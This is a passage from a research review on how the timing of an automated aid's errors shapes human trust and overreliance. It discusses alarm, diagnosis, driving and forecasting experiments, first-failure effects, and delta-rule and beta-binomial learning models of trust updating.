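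The results still help predict what people will think of an aid at the end of a session. If a hospital tries an aid for a month and then asks staff whether to keep it, mistakes in the last week may affect their answer more than mistakes in the first.

Ratings taken at the end of an experiment, however, are not always lower after late errors than after early ones. In the driving experiment by Manchon and colleagues, final trust was higher after a late failure than after an early one. Luebbers and colleagues cite a study in which people watched an ultimate frisbee player perform skills in ascending or descending order of ability. People who judged the player only at the end showed a primacy effect, and people who judged each skill as they saw it did not. Late errors are more recent when people give a closing rating, which increases their influence, but something else can outweigh this.

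Luebbers and colleagues recommend reducing the influence of the ending by averaging ratings collected throughout a session, or by continuing the session for a while after a failure. They warn that frequent questionnaires can bore or tire participants. If the questions are about the aid as a whole, averaging also gives early experience more influence, as it did in the experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues.

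### Whether late errors made people check more

Sanchez's count of key presses avoids some of these problems because it covers the whole hour-long session. Participants checked most when errors were spread throughout the session, whereas if late errors did the most damage to reliance, the late-error group should have checked most. The only significant difference between schedules was between the spread and early conditions. Sanchez puts the finding more broadly in his discussion, writing that people relied more on the alarm in both the early and late conditions than in the spread one.

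A total for the whole hour could also hide a sharp rise in checking after late errors, because it includes the 30 faultless minutes in which people in the late-error group gradually stopped checking. Sanchez fitted straight lines to the share of participants who checked in each half of the session as well. The table shows the start and end values of the second-half lines for younger adults. It covers the most useful check for each type of error, which was looking outside while the alarm was silent for people who experienced misses, and while it was sounding for people who experienced false alarms.

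| Main type of error | Errors early: minute 30 | Errors early: minute 60 | Errors late: minute 30 | Errors late: minute 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 74% | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| False alarms | 68% | 60% | 63% | 99% |

At the end of the hour, people checked more if the errors had come late, which matches the trust ratings. But the late errors had only just happened, so it is fairer to compare the early-error group at minute 30 with the late-error group at minute 60, when both had seen their last error a minute or two before. For misses, the checking rates at those points were similar, at 74% and 67%, so late misses seem to have done no more damage than early ones. For false alarms, the rates were 68% and 99%, which suggests that late false alarms had a stronger effect.

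These figures are rough, because each group had only ten people and none of the four lines accounts for as much as a fifth of the variation in checking. But they suggest that behaviour can recover more slowly than trust. Half an hour after the early misses, 45% of participants were still looking outside while the alarm was silent, compared with 26% at minute 30 in the group whose errors were about to begin. Early false alarms had less lasting effect. At the end, 60% of participants were still checking alarms, but about as many did so in the late-error group at minute 30, so many may have checked out of habit or caution.

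Other behavioural evidence is limited. Luebbers and colleagues report that in another experiment by Desai and colleagues, people were slightly more likely to take control from a robot when its reliability dropped in the middle or later part of a run than at the beginning. However, the experiment lacked the statistical power to establish the difference.

### Raised expectations as a rival explanation

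Sanchez offers another explanation for his result. The late-error group saw the alarm work perfectly for 30 minutes, which may have raised their expectations and made the sudden errors disappointing. On this account, the errors did more damage because they followed good performance, not because they came close to the questionnaire. The spread schedule also fits this explanation, since its first error came within two minutes, before participants had time to start expecting perfection.

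Participants had some reason to expect errors. Sanchez told them that the alarm was very reliable but not perfect, and in a five-minute practice session it missed one deer and gave one false alarm. After thirty minutes without an error, they could still have come to believe that such errors were rare.

The other two experiments have the same problem, because their late failures followed better performance. But some of their results are hard to explain by expectations alone. The robot in the middle-failure group began with a success, and participants still remembered it as favourably as the robot that began by failing. In the image experiment, a severe error at a random point came after several correct classifications on average, yet trust was no lower than after a severe error on the first image. If earlier good performance made an error more harmful, and the effect lasted until the final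 questionnaire, trust should have been lower in both cases. However, the robot had only one full success before its performance declined, much less than half an hour of faultless alarms.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a group to Sanchez's design. For this group, the alarm would work perfectly for 30 minutes, make its errors over the next 30 and then work perfectly for another 30 before the questionnaire. If this group still trusted the alarm less than a group that had errors at the start followed by 30 error-free minutes, the perfect beginning would be the likely cause. If the two groups gave similar ratings, the low trust in the original experiment would more likely be due to the errors being recent.

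## The view that the first failure after correct advice is a distinct event

Sanchez suggested that late errors did more damage because they followed 30 faultless minutes. Some researchers go further and treat the first failure, meaning the first wrong advice a participant receives, as different from every later one. If they are right, whether the participant has already seen the aid make a mistake matters more than which half of the session the error falls in.

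Researchers use "first failure effect" for two separate claims. The detection claim is that people often miss the first failure because they have stopped checking an aid that has always been right. The trust claim is that trust falls further after the first failure than after later ones.

If many people miss the first failure, average trust scores can hide how much it affects those who notice it, because people who don't notice a failure have no reason to lose trust. Suppose 50 of 100 participants notice the first failure and lose 30 points of trust each, while 90 notice the second and lose 20 points each. Average trust then falls by 15 points after the first failure and by 18 after the second. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the second failure reduced trust more, even though people who noticed both lost more trust after the first.

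### Where the two claims come from

An early source for the detection claim is Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), who studied people monitoring an automated system for a single failure. In *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, Wickens and Xu (2002) reviewed research on imperfect automation and distinguished the costs of an initial failure from those of subsequent ones. They also found that an aid's overall reliability was only weakly related to how much harm its failures did, so other factors, such as what people expected of the aid, may also matter.

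The trust claim also comes from Wickens and Xu. According to Sanchez, they argued that the first failure can reduce trust and reliance more than later ones, and that the size of this effect depends largely on what participants hear about the aid beforehand. Someone who expects a perfect aid learns much more from its first mistake than someone who has heard that it is right nine times out of ten.

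The early evidence was mixed. Sanchez cites flight-simulator experiments by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu (2002) as evidence against a first failure effect, though he found partial evidence for one in his own late-error group. Any such effect is also hard to explain, because a failure staged after a long run of correct advice is both the first one the participant has seen and a sudden break in good performance. To separate these explanations, researchers need some participants who see a failure before the same run of correct advice.

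### A wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct ones

Reichenbach and colleagues used this design in their experiment with the simulated life-support system. The 88 engineering students spent about four hours on the first day learning to run the system and diagnose seven faults without help. On the second day they had to pass a test. They first used the aid on the third day, in a short practice trial in which it diagnosed every fault correctly. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis before confirming it.

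In the main session, a red alarm signalled each fault. If the student confirmed the aid's diagnosis, the aid carried out the repair. The alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so students could find out they had accepted a bad diagnosis. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22. Two groups received 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour and then a wrong one. The other two received 20 correct diagnoses over two hours and then a wrong one. In one group of each pair, the session also began with a wrong diagnosis, so the final one was their second. All the students expected to work for two and a half hours, so they couldn't anticipate when the session would end. The table shows how many students made a commission error on the final diagnosis.

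| Earlier failure | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Students who had already seen the aid fail made significantly fewer commission errors. The length of the run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among students with no earlier failure, commission errors were less common after the longer run, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

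These results support the detection claim, although 35 of the 44 students who were seeing their first failure caught it. They also suggest that experience protects people in a way that a warning doesn't, since every student had heard that the aid could be wrong and one in five still followed its first wrong diagnosis. However, besides lowering students' opinion of the aid, the early failure may have led them to think the researchers were interested in whether they would catch wrong diagnoses, which would make anyone more careful.

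### Two feedback loops

Reichenbach and colleagues use two feedback loops to explain how trust and checking develop. In the positive loop, correct advice raises trust, and people who trust the aid more put less effort into checking it. If nothing goes wrong, they learn that they can get away with this, and they check even less. In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust, so people check more carefully and are more likely to catch the next failure. The researchers expected a single failure to have a much stronger effect than a single piece of correct advice.

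The evidence for the negative loop is good. Among the students who worked for two hours, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% among those who had not. The gap lasted for the whole session even as trust recovered, so people can come to trust an aid again and still keep the habit of checking it. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the trust lost through one early failure. This figure is approximate because the last trust rating before the second failure came after only 15.

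There is less evidence for the positive loop. Trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks in the group that had seen no failure. But if growing trust leads people to check less, students should have opened fewer readings as the session went on and made more commission errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. Neither happened. One possible reason is that the training and the warning kept checking so close to 100% that a small decline would have been hard to detect.

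Another possibility is that people check less without skipping anything essential. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report this experiment and an earlier one on 56 students, in which the aid was right for three blocks and then failed for the first time. As the earlier experiment went on, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not strictly necessary, but kept opening just over 90% of the necessary ones. This suggests that they were becoming more efficient rather than careless.

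### Three routes to a commission error

In the main experiment, 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen when the researchers questioned them immediately afterwards. The last student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but followed it anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

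Reichenbach and colleagues describe the group of four as "looking but not seeing". Three of them remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings they had checked.

These answers could reflect faulty memory rather than inattention. A normal nitrogen flow was a symptom of the fault that the aid had wrongly diagnosed, so a student who had just accepted the diagnosis might have worked out what the reading should have been and reported that.

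Manzey and colleagues' earlier experiment provides evidence that doesn't depend on memory. Eighteen students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the failure spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, but those who missed it did not, which suggests that they didn't notice the contradiction. The fault wasn't especially hard to identify, since 92.9% of students working without an aid diagnosed it correctly.

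The kind of failure also affects how much harm it does. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. The aid then gave some participants a wrong diagnosis and others none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly slowed people down. People who receive wrong advice have no cue that they need to do the work themselves, as they would if the advice were missing.

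Wickens and colleagues gave each participant only one kind of failure, either wrong advice or missing advice. They note that earlier comparisons of the two had not controlled for how much participants expected an error. If the same people had experienced both, the second failure would no longer have surprised them.

### One critical event per person

Each participant can have only one first failure, so an experiment on first failures gets a single yes-or-no result from each person. Researchers can make its estimates more precise only by adding participants, whereas in most experiments on reliance they can also add trials.

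The results are imprecise even with 88 participants. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions based on small counts, runs from about 11% to 35% for the 9 commission errors among the 44 students with no earlier failure, and from about 1% to 15% for the 2 errors among the 44 with an earlier failure. The intervals overlap slightly, although the difference between the groups is statistically significant (p < 0.03). Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to counts this small, gives p = 0.049, so reclassifying one student could have made the difference non-significant.

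The evidence on run length is weaker still. Among students with no earlier failure, the commission error rate was 13.6 percentage points lower after the longer run. But with only 22 students in each group, the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 36 points to an increase of about 11. This is evidence against a longer run making people much more careless, but a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the error rate from 15% to 30%, the researchers would have needed about 120 people in each group.

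The experiment also compared only two run lengths, 5 and 20 correct diagnoses, and participants had already seen correct diagnoses in the practice trial. If people relax after the first three or four correct diagnoses and change little after that, the two runs would produce similar results even though the run has a large effect.

A result based on a single critical event also depends on the particular mistake and setting. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one earlier experiment with a similar task, and 75% did in another. The result of one staged failure is therefore weak evidence of how often people miss first failures in general. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving different participants different wrong diagnoses, so that the result doesn't depend on how easy one of them is to spot.

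### Whether trust falls further after the first failure

Comparing the two groups that worked for two hours also tests the trust claim. Both received 20 correct diagnoses immediately before the final wrong one, so neither the length of the run nor the time of the failure can explain a difference between them. In the group seeing its first failure, trust fell sharply, to slightly below its level at the start of the session. Students seeing their second failure also lost trust, but Reichenbach and colleagues report a smaller drop than after a first failure.

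However, students who had seen an early failure already trusted the aid less, so they had less trust to lose. On the study's 10-point scale, a fall from 9 to 6 is bigger than a fall from 7.5 to 5, but both are drops of a third. Reichenbach and colleagues found that trust developed differently in the two groups over the whole session, but they did not report a separate test of whether the first failure caused a larger drop than the second.

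*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reduces the problem of different starting levels in a driving-simulator experiment. Forty drivers completed a 15-minute motorway drive in which an automated car twice swerved strongly into the next lane. The swerves came a little over two minutes apart, either early or late in the drive. Drivers rated their trust on a seven-point scale ten seconds after each swerve and at several other points.

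Among the drivers whose car swerved early, trust fell significantly after the first swerve. Ten seconds after the second swerve, which was just like the first, trust was already rising again. This fits the trust claim well, because the second failure came so soon that trust had little time to recover. The drivers may have learned from the first swerve that the car would return to its lane without an accident, and so found the second less alarming.

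Ebinger and colleagues also compared the early and late swerves. The first early swerve came after about two minutes of driving and reduced trust by 31% of its previous level. The first late swerve came after about ten minutes and reduced it by 35%. The difference was not significant, so there is again no clear sign that trust falls further when the first failure follows a longer faultless run. But with 20 drivers in each group, the true relative drop after the late swerve could have been anywhere from about 12 percentage points smaller to about 19 points larger than after the early one.

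These drivers had all seen the car make mistakes, since they had just completed a drive in heavy rain in which it swerved slightly four times. Ebinger and colleagues told them that each drive used a different version of the system, but the drivers may still have expected some swerving.

Failures after the first can also cause a large loss of trust. Lee and Moray (1992), who studied people running a simulated plant, found that a failure reduced trust significantly when it followed a period of reliable operation but had little effect when it followed other failures. During a long series of failures, trust began to rise. This suggests that people react to the contrast with the aid's recent performance, and that any failure after a reliable period can surprise them. Reichenbach and colleagues' results suggest that having seen an earlier failure reduces the impact of a later one even after 20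 correct diagnoses, but that conclusion depends on how one adjusts for the lower starting level. General models of trust updating may also explain both patterns without treating the first failure as special.

### First mistakes by computers and people

One common explanation for the trust claim is that people expect machines to be perfect but assume that human advisors make mistakes. A first mistake therefore contradicts their expectations only when the advisor is a computer. If this is right, people should lose more confidence in a computer than in a human advisor after the same error.

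In Prahl and Van Swol (2017), participants made 14 forecasts with advice from either a computer or a person, and the advice on trial 7 was bad. Participants then abandoned the computer faster than the human advisor. Six pieces of good advice came before the bad one, so participants had time to form high expectations.

*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) did not find the same immediate reaction. Over ten rounds, people used advice from an algorithm or a human expert to forecast water levels and decide how high to stack sandbags against a flood, with feedback after each round. The two advisors gave identical advice, which was badly wrong in the first round and good in the other nine. Participants' tokens determined their bonus, and anyone who followed the first piece of advice lost 30% of their initial tokens. The analysis covered 87 people.

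From the first round to the second, the weight of advice changed about equally for the algorithm and the expert. The estimated difference between the two changes was 0.007, with a margin of error of about ±0.27, which is large relative to the average weight of 0.36. Leffrang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed a difference.

This result doesn't contradict Prahl and Van Swol's, because participants received the bad advice before they had seen the advisor get anything right. They had seen the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods, which might have substituted for experience of good advice. But before the first round, they rated the algorithm no more favourably than the expert, so nothing suggests they expected it to be perfect. A fairer test would use the same flood task and vary only whether the bad advice came on round 1 or round 7.

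From the second round to the tenth, people increased their use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the expert's. The difference was 0.28, or 0.32 after adjusting for people's initial expectations, and only the adjusted difference was significant at the 5% level. Leffrang and colleagues interpret this as faster recovery from the error. But no group received good advice throughout, so people might have come to favour the algorithm even if it had never made a mistake.

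Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, come closer to testing the explanation, because their advisors performed perfectly before making mistakes. Participants judged simulated medical X-rays with support they believed came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. After the period of mistakes, the support became perfect again. Trust, perceived reliability and reliance rose, fell and recovered, and participants were no less forgiving towards the AI than towards the people. They trusted the human expert most, the AI less and the novice least.

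These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people expect perfection only from machines. They don't rule out a first failure effect, since the first mistake may come as a shock whether a person or a machine makes it. Rieger and colleagues also found that reliance recovered along with trust, whereas the students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment kept checking closely after their trust had mostly returned. Those students had spent hours learning how to verify a diagnosis and could keep doing it with little effort.

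### What a staged first failure measures

When researchers place the first failure after a run of correct advice, they measure overreliance among people who have never seen the aid fail. The result helps predict how people respond to a new system's first mistake, but it is a poor estimate of how experienced users behave.

An aid that is wrong in 5% of cases makes about 10 mistakes over 200 cases, and only one of them is the user's first. If users followed each wrong diagnosis at the 20.5% rate that Reichenbach and colleagues found for first failures, they would follow about two of the ten. If the rate fell to 4.5% after the first failure, they would follow about 0.6 on average. Applying the first-failure rate to all ten mistakes would then overstate overreliance more than threefold.

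The lower rate may not apply to experienced users either. Reichenbach and colleagues measured it at the second failure, at most about two hours after the first. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real workplaces such effects usually develop over months and years. Someone who last saw the aid fail a year ago may have become less careful again.

Experience with one type of error may also fail to protect people against another. Most of Sanchez's participants, for example, had seen about ten errors of the opposite kind but still missed the final, unusual one.

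If an aid errs once in several thousand cases, most users may never have seen it make a mistake, so a staged first failure represents their situation fairly well. If an aid errs every day, researchers can let participants discover a few errors before measurement starts and count only the wrong advice that follows. When a schedule contains several errors, they can also report the first one separately. For example, the average over the 12 wrong mammogram ratings in the study by Dratsch and colleagues combines one first failure with eleven later ones.

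## The view that order effects follow from ordinary learning

People learn about an aid as they use it, and almost any way of learning from one trial to the next makes the order of the aid's errors matter. On this view, researchers can explain order effects if they know how reliable a participant thinks the aid is before each piece of advice and how far the result changes that belief. They don't need to assume a special process that protects first impressions, favours endings or singles out the first failure.

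If the view is right, people who follow a single rule can seem more affected by early errors in one experiment and more affected by late errors in another, because the researchers measured different things.

### Two learning rules

The delta rule moves a belief a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome:

r_t = r_(t−1) + α(outcome − r_(t−1))

Here r_t is the participant's estimate, after trial t, of how likely the aid is to be right. The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. With a belief of 0.70 and a learning rate of 0.1, correct advice raises the belief to 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.73, and wrong advice lowers it to 0.70 − 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.63.

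The delta rule gives recent outcomes more weight. With α = 0.1, the last of 20 outcomes has a weight of 0.1 in the final belief, while the first has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9^19, or about 0.014.

The beta-binomial rule treats all outcomes equally. The participant starts as if they had already seen the aid be right p times and wrong q times, then adds each new result to the count:

belief = (p + number right) / (p + q + number of trials)

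Statisticians write a person's starting belief about an aid's reliability as Beta(p, q). Someone who starts at Beta(7, 3) has a belief of 0.70 and holds it as firmly as if it came from ten earlier trials. The final belief depends only on the total numbers of correct and incorrect trials, so their order has no effect. Updating this way is ideal when the aid's reliability never changes.

The two rules differ in how much a single error lowers the belief. Under the delta rule with α = 0.1, an error always removes 10% of the current belief, so the drop is larger when the belief is high. Under the beta-binomial rule, each result changes the belief less as results accumulate. Starting from Beta(7, 3), an error on trial 1 lowers the belief from 0.70 to 0.64, but an error after 16 correct answers lowers it only from 0.88 to 0.85.

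Both patterns resemble results that other researchers have explained differently. Kim, Yang and Zhang found that an error reduced reliance more when people had just started using an algorithm, as the beta-binomial rule predicts. In Ebinger and colleagues' driving experiment, the first swerve reduced drivers' trust by about a third whether it came early or late, as the delta rule predicts. However, the delta rule also predicts that the second early swerve would reduce trust by another third, but trust was already rising ten seconds after it.

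### Four errors in 20 trials

Suppose an aid makes 4 errors in 20 trials, and a participant starts with a belief of 0.70. The table shows each rule's predictions for three error schedules, using a learning rate of 0.1 for the delta rule and a Beta(7, 3) prior for the beta-binomial rule. The session mean is the participant's average belief just before each of the 20 trials. The last column is the average just before each of the four errors.

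| Rule | Errors on trials | Final belief | Session mean | Mean on error trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 1–4 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Delta | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Delta | 17–20 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Beta-binomial | 1–4 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Beta-binomial | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Beta-binomial | 17–20 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Under the delta rule, early errors lower the session mean more than late errors do (0.70 against 0.84), while late errors lower the final belief more (0.62 against 0.90), even though the participant learns in the same way throughout.

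Someone who updates by the beta-binomial rule reaches the same final belief whatever the order of the trials, but their average belief over the session still depends on that order. An order effect on a session average is therefore not evidence of bias.

The schedule also changes measured overreliance. If participants follow the advice with a probability equal to their belief, then under the delta rule they would follow 60% of the wrong advice when the errors come first and 81% when they come last, although the aid is wrong equally often. The early-error group looks more careful because participants meet the first error before they have built up any trust, and each error then makes them warier of the next.

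The difference can be much larger if people follow the aid only when they think it is more reliable than they are. For example, a participant might expect to be right 65% of the time without help. If the four errors come first, the participant's belief before each one is 0.70, 0.63, 0.57 and 0.51, so they follow only the first. They then ignore the aid until trial 10, when their belief has climbed back above 0.65. If the errors come last, the belief before each one is 0.94, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.69, so they follow all four. Overreliance is therefore 25% when the errors come first and 100% when they come last.

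### Learning when reliability changes without warning

To find out which rule describes people best, researchers need a belief rating after every trial. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) uses such ratings from three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. Participants classified ships on a simulated surveillance display and then received an aid's recommendation, which they could accept or reject. After learning whether the aid had been right, they estimated the probability that its next classification would be correct. Hutchinson and colleagues recruited 260 students, of whom 20 were excluded because they didn't seem to be engaging with the estimates.

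Each student classified 120 or 160 ships in one of eight conditions. In the first experiment, the aid was 90% or 60% reliable for the first 40 decisions and 75% reliable afterwards. In the second, its reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions, starting high for one group and low for another. A third group had an aid that was 75% reliable throughout. In the third experiment, reliability started at 90%, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 decisions and then returned to 90%. Nobody warned the students about these changes.

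Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each student's estimates and compared them using a score that penalises extra parameters. The best overall was a two-kernel delta rule, in which the participant keeps two running beliefs with different learning rates. The slow belief changes little after each result, and the participant normally reports it. The fast belief reacts strongly to the latest results. When the two differ by more than a threshold, the participant infers that the aid has changed and reports the fast belief instead.

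The two-kernel rule performed best in seven of the eight conditions. In the eighth, a model in which people recall a single past experience did better, but only because one student responded unusually. The ordinary delta rule usually came second. Its single learning rate couldn't account for both the large swings after each piece of advice and the slow drift over dozens of decisions.

Average fitted slow rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 across the conditions, fast rates from 0.11 to 0.44, and thresholds from 0.15 to 0.35. In one condition, the averages were a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.30. These values produce an extreme recency effect in the 20-trial example. If the errors come last, the two beliefs diverge after the second error, the participant switches to the fast one, and the final belief is 0.18. If the errors come first, the belief falls to 0.12 after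 the fourth error, but one correct answer brings the two beliefs close enough for the participant to return to the slow one, at 0.63. The final belief is then 0.77. Average parameters may not describe any individual, and few people would change their belief so abruptly, but the example shows how a run of errors can sharply reduce trust and a little correct advice can restore most of it.

The slow belief can also explain lasting damage. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), which reports the two experiments with the largest changes, found that after a period of low reliability, students' estimates remained lower even once the aid was highly reliable again. Suppose reliability falls from 90% to 50% for 40 decisions and a participant has a slow learning rate of 0.02. By the end of those 40 decisions, their slow belief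 is on average 22 percentage points lower than it would have been without the drop. It is still 10 points lower after another 40 decisions at 90%, and 4 points lower after 80. Slow learning alone might therefore explain an effect that lasts an entire session.

In every condition, the beta-binomial rule was the best model for at most 9% of the students whom Strickland and colleagues could clearly classify. It can't explain why the latest result affected the next estimate so strongly. This recency effect also wasn't a sensible response to how the aid behaved from one decision to the next. The researchers fixed the number of errors in each set of eight or ten ships, so an error made another error in the same set less likely. In the 90% reliable periods of the third experiment, for example, each set of ten contained exactly one error. A student who had just seen it could in principle have been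 certain of the aid until the next set began, but students typically lowered their estimates after an error.

These results concern what people believe about an aid, but their reliance on it doesn't always match those beliefs. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students accepted more advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classifications, much like the participant with 65% confidence above. But after a period of low reliability, students' estimates of the aid's reliability and their acceptance of its advice diverged. A model that predicts belief accurately may therefore still mispredict overreliance.

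### Participants who barely update

Strickland and colleagues identified a clear best model for 83% of the students. They report that a constant belief with some random variation best described between 7% and 47% of these students, depending on the condition, although their table gives 4% for one condition. These figures exclude students who had given long runs of identical default or extreme answers.

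Some of these students may have had little to learn. In the third experiment, the researchers told everyone at the start that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. The share who appeared not to learn was 47% when reliability dropped to 70%, 26% when it dropped to 50% and 4% when it dropped to 30%. A student in the 70% group who kept answering 90% would have been correct for three-quarters of the session.

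*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses a dataset in which unchanged ratings are even more common. It covers 240 people who completed ten trials with an AI on each of three tasks: grammar, travel planning and answering questions about images. After each trial, they learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. Their rating didn't change in 67% of cases.

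These flat ratings can make a mixture of people and trials look like uniformly slow learning. Biswas and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that a beta-binomial learner would make. On average, people moved about half as far, but on trials where their rating changed, they moved about 95% as far. Selecting those trials favours large changes, as Biswas and colleagues acknowledge, so the second figure doesn't prove that people update almost perfectly whenever they update. But the results show that an average learning rate can be a poor description of nearly everyone.

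People's beliefs can change without their ratings changing. Someone whose belief rises from 0.80 to 0.82, for example, may not move the slider. But the people whose ratings never moved in 30 trials ended up less accurate than the others. Their ratings were about 30 percentage points away from the AI's actual accuracy at both the start and the end of a task, while everyone else's error fell from about 31 points to 21.

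Participants who don't update their beliefs reduce the average order effect. If 30% of participants kept their starting belief of 0.70 and the rest followed the delta rule in the 20-trial example, the average gap in final belief between early and late errors would be 0.20 instead of 0.28. If many participants are inattentive, researchers could miss an order effect that is strong among the others.

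A person's starting beliefs can also make learning harder. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 participants judged whether an AI was right in each of 50 trials, using only its stated confidence, and received feedback after every judgement. For one group, the confidence scores were reversed, so the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group were still at most 60% accurate, compared with fewer than 15% in the groups with ordinary, inflated or understated confidence.

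Li and Steyvers explained these results with a version of the delta rule that, after each trial, updates both a person's general trust in the AI and how much they read into its confidence. Successful and unsuccessful learners both started out thinking that high confidence meant high accuracy, but they differed in their learning rates. The unsuccessful learners came to treat confidence as uninformative but never learned that high confidence meant low accuracy. A low learning rate was enough to preserve the impressions they had brought to the experiment, which an observer might describe as first impressions that had stuck.

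### Why trust falls further than it rises

The simplest delta rule depends only on whether the aid was right. Yang and colleagues used the trust ratings from their picture-recognition experiment to test whether other features of a trial also matter. The table shows the average change in trust, on a 100-point scale, for the six common combinations of first answer, advice and final answer.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
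|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice moved trust two to four times as far as right advice. The delta rule produces this pattern with a single learning rate, so the pattern need not mean, as researchers often infer, that people give failures too much weight. If an aid is right on 80% of trials, it succeeds four times for every failure, so trust stays level only if each failure lowers it four times as much as each success raises it. Under the delta rule, a belief of 0.80 moves in proportion to its distance from the outcome, which is 0.80 after a failure and 0.20 after a success.

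The final levels of trust are better evidence that failures carry extra weight. After the last trial, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable. A delta rule with equal learning rates for successes and failures would eventually settle around the aid's true reliability, so trust in all three groups was lower than the rule predicts. But the comparison is loose, because a trust rating isn't an estimate of reliability.

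*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) builds this extra weight into a version of the beta-binomial rule. A success adds one amount to the count of successes, and a failure adds a different amount to the count of failures. Guo and Yang fitted the model to the trust ratings that 39 people gave threat-detecting drones after each of 100 trials, and failures had the larger weight for most of them. If a failure weighs 2.5 times as much as a success, trust in an 80% reliable aid settles at 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 2.5), or about 62%.

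Their model predicted people's trust with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. It received a new trust rating every ten trials, which made prediction easier. It did badly for some participants, including people whose trust fluctuated and four who reported almost no trust throughout. The model's final belief still depends only on the weighted totals, not on the order of trials. The strong recency effects in the ship-classification experiments suggest that ignoring order is a mistake, at least when reliability changes.

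Yang and colleagues' other findings are harder to explain with a rule based only on the aid's successes and failures. When participants had first chosen the right picture and the aid recommended the wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one. The aid made the same mistake in both cases, but participants lost less trust when it did them no harm, a pattern psychologists call outcome bias. The corresponding difference after correct advice (1.9 against 1.6) was not significant.

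People also judged the aid against their own performance (a contrast effect). Correct advice raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2 points). Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the first answer had been right (5.0 points) than when it had been wrong (4.2 points), but this difference could be due to chance.

Outcome bias is another reason late errors can reduce trust more than early ones. If trust has built up before the errors occur, more people follow the wrong advice, and those who follow it lose more trust than those who don't. The effect is probably small. If 80% of people whose first answer was right follow a late error and 60% follow an early one, the average loss of trust is 4.7 points for the late error and 4.5 for the early one.

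Because of the contrast effect, the difficulty of the trials matters as well as their order. Correct advice builds less trust on easy cases, which participants can already answer themselves, than on hard ones. Two schedules with errors on the same trials could therefore produce different levels of trust if their hard cases fall in different places.

The effect of early trials also depends on what participants believe at the start. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on a chatbot was high from the first conversations and fell when people had evidence of mistakes, but that a run of accurate answers did little to increase it. The delta rule predicts this for anyone with a high starting belief. With a belief of 0.90 and a learning rate of 0.1, a correct answer adds 1 percentage point and a wrong one removes 9.

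### From trust on one trial to reliance on the next

Learning can produce order effects on reliance only if an error lowers trust and the lower trust then makes people less likely to follow the next piece of advice. Yang and colleagues' results provide evidence for the first step. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) studied the second in *Adjust for Trust*.

The researchers gave each participant 30 problems, with advice from a simulated AI. Sixty people with university degrees answered science questions, half with an AI whose stated confidence was accurate and half with an overconfident one. Twenty doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers looked at the next problem only if the participant's first answer to it differed from the AI's.

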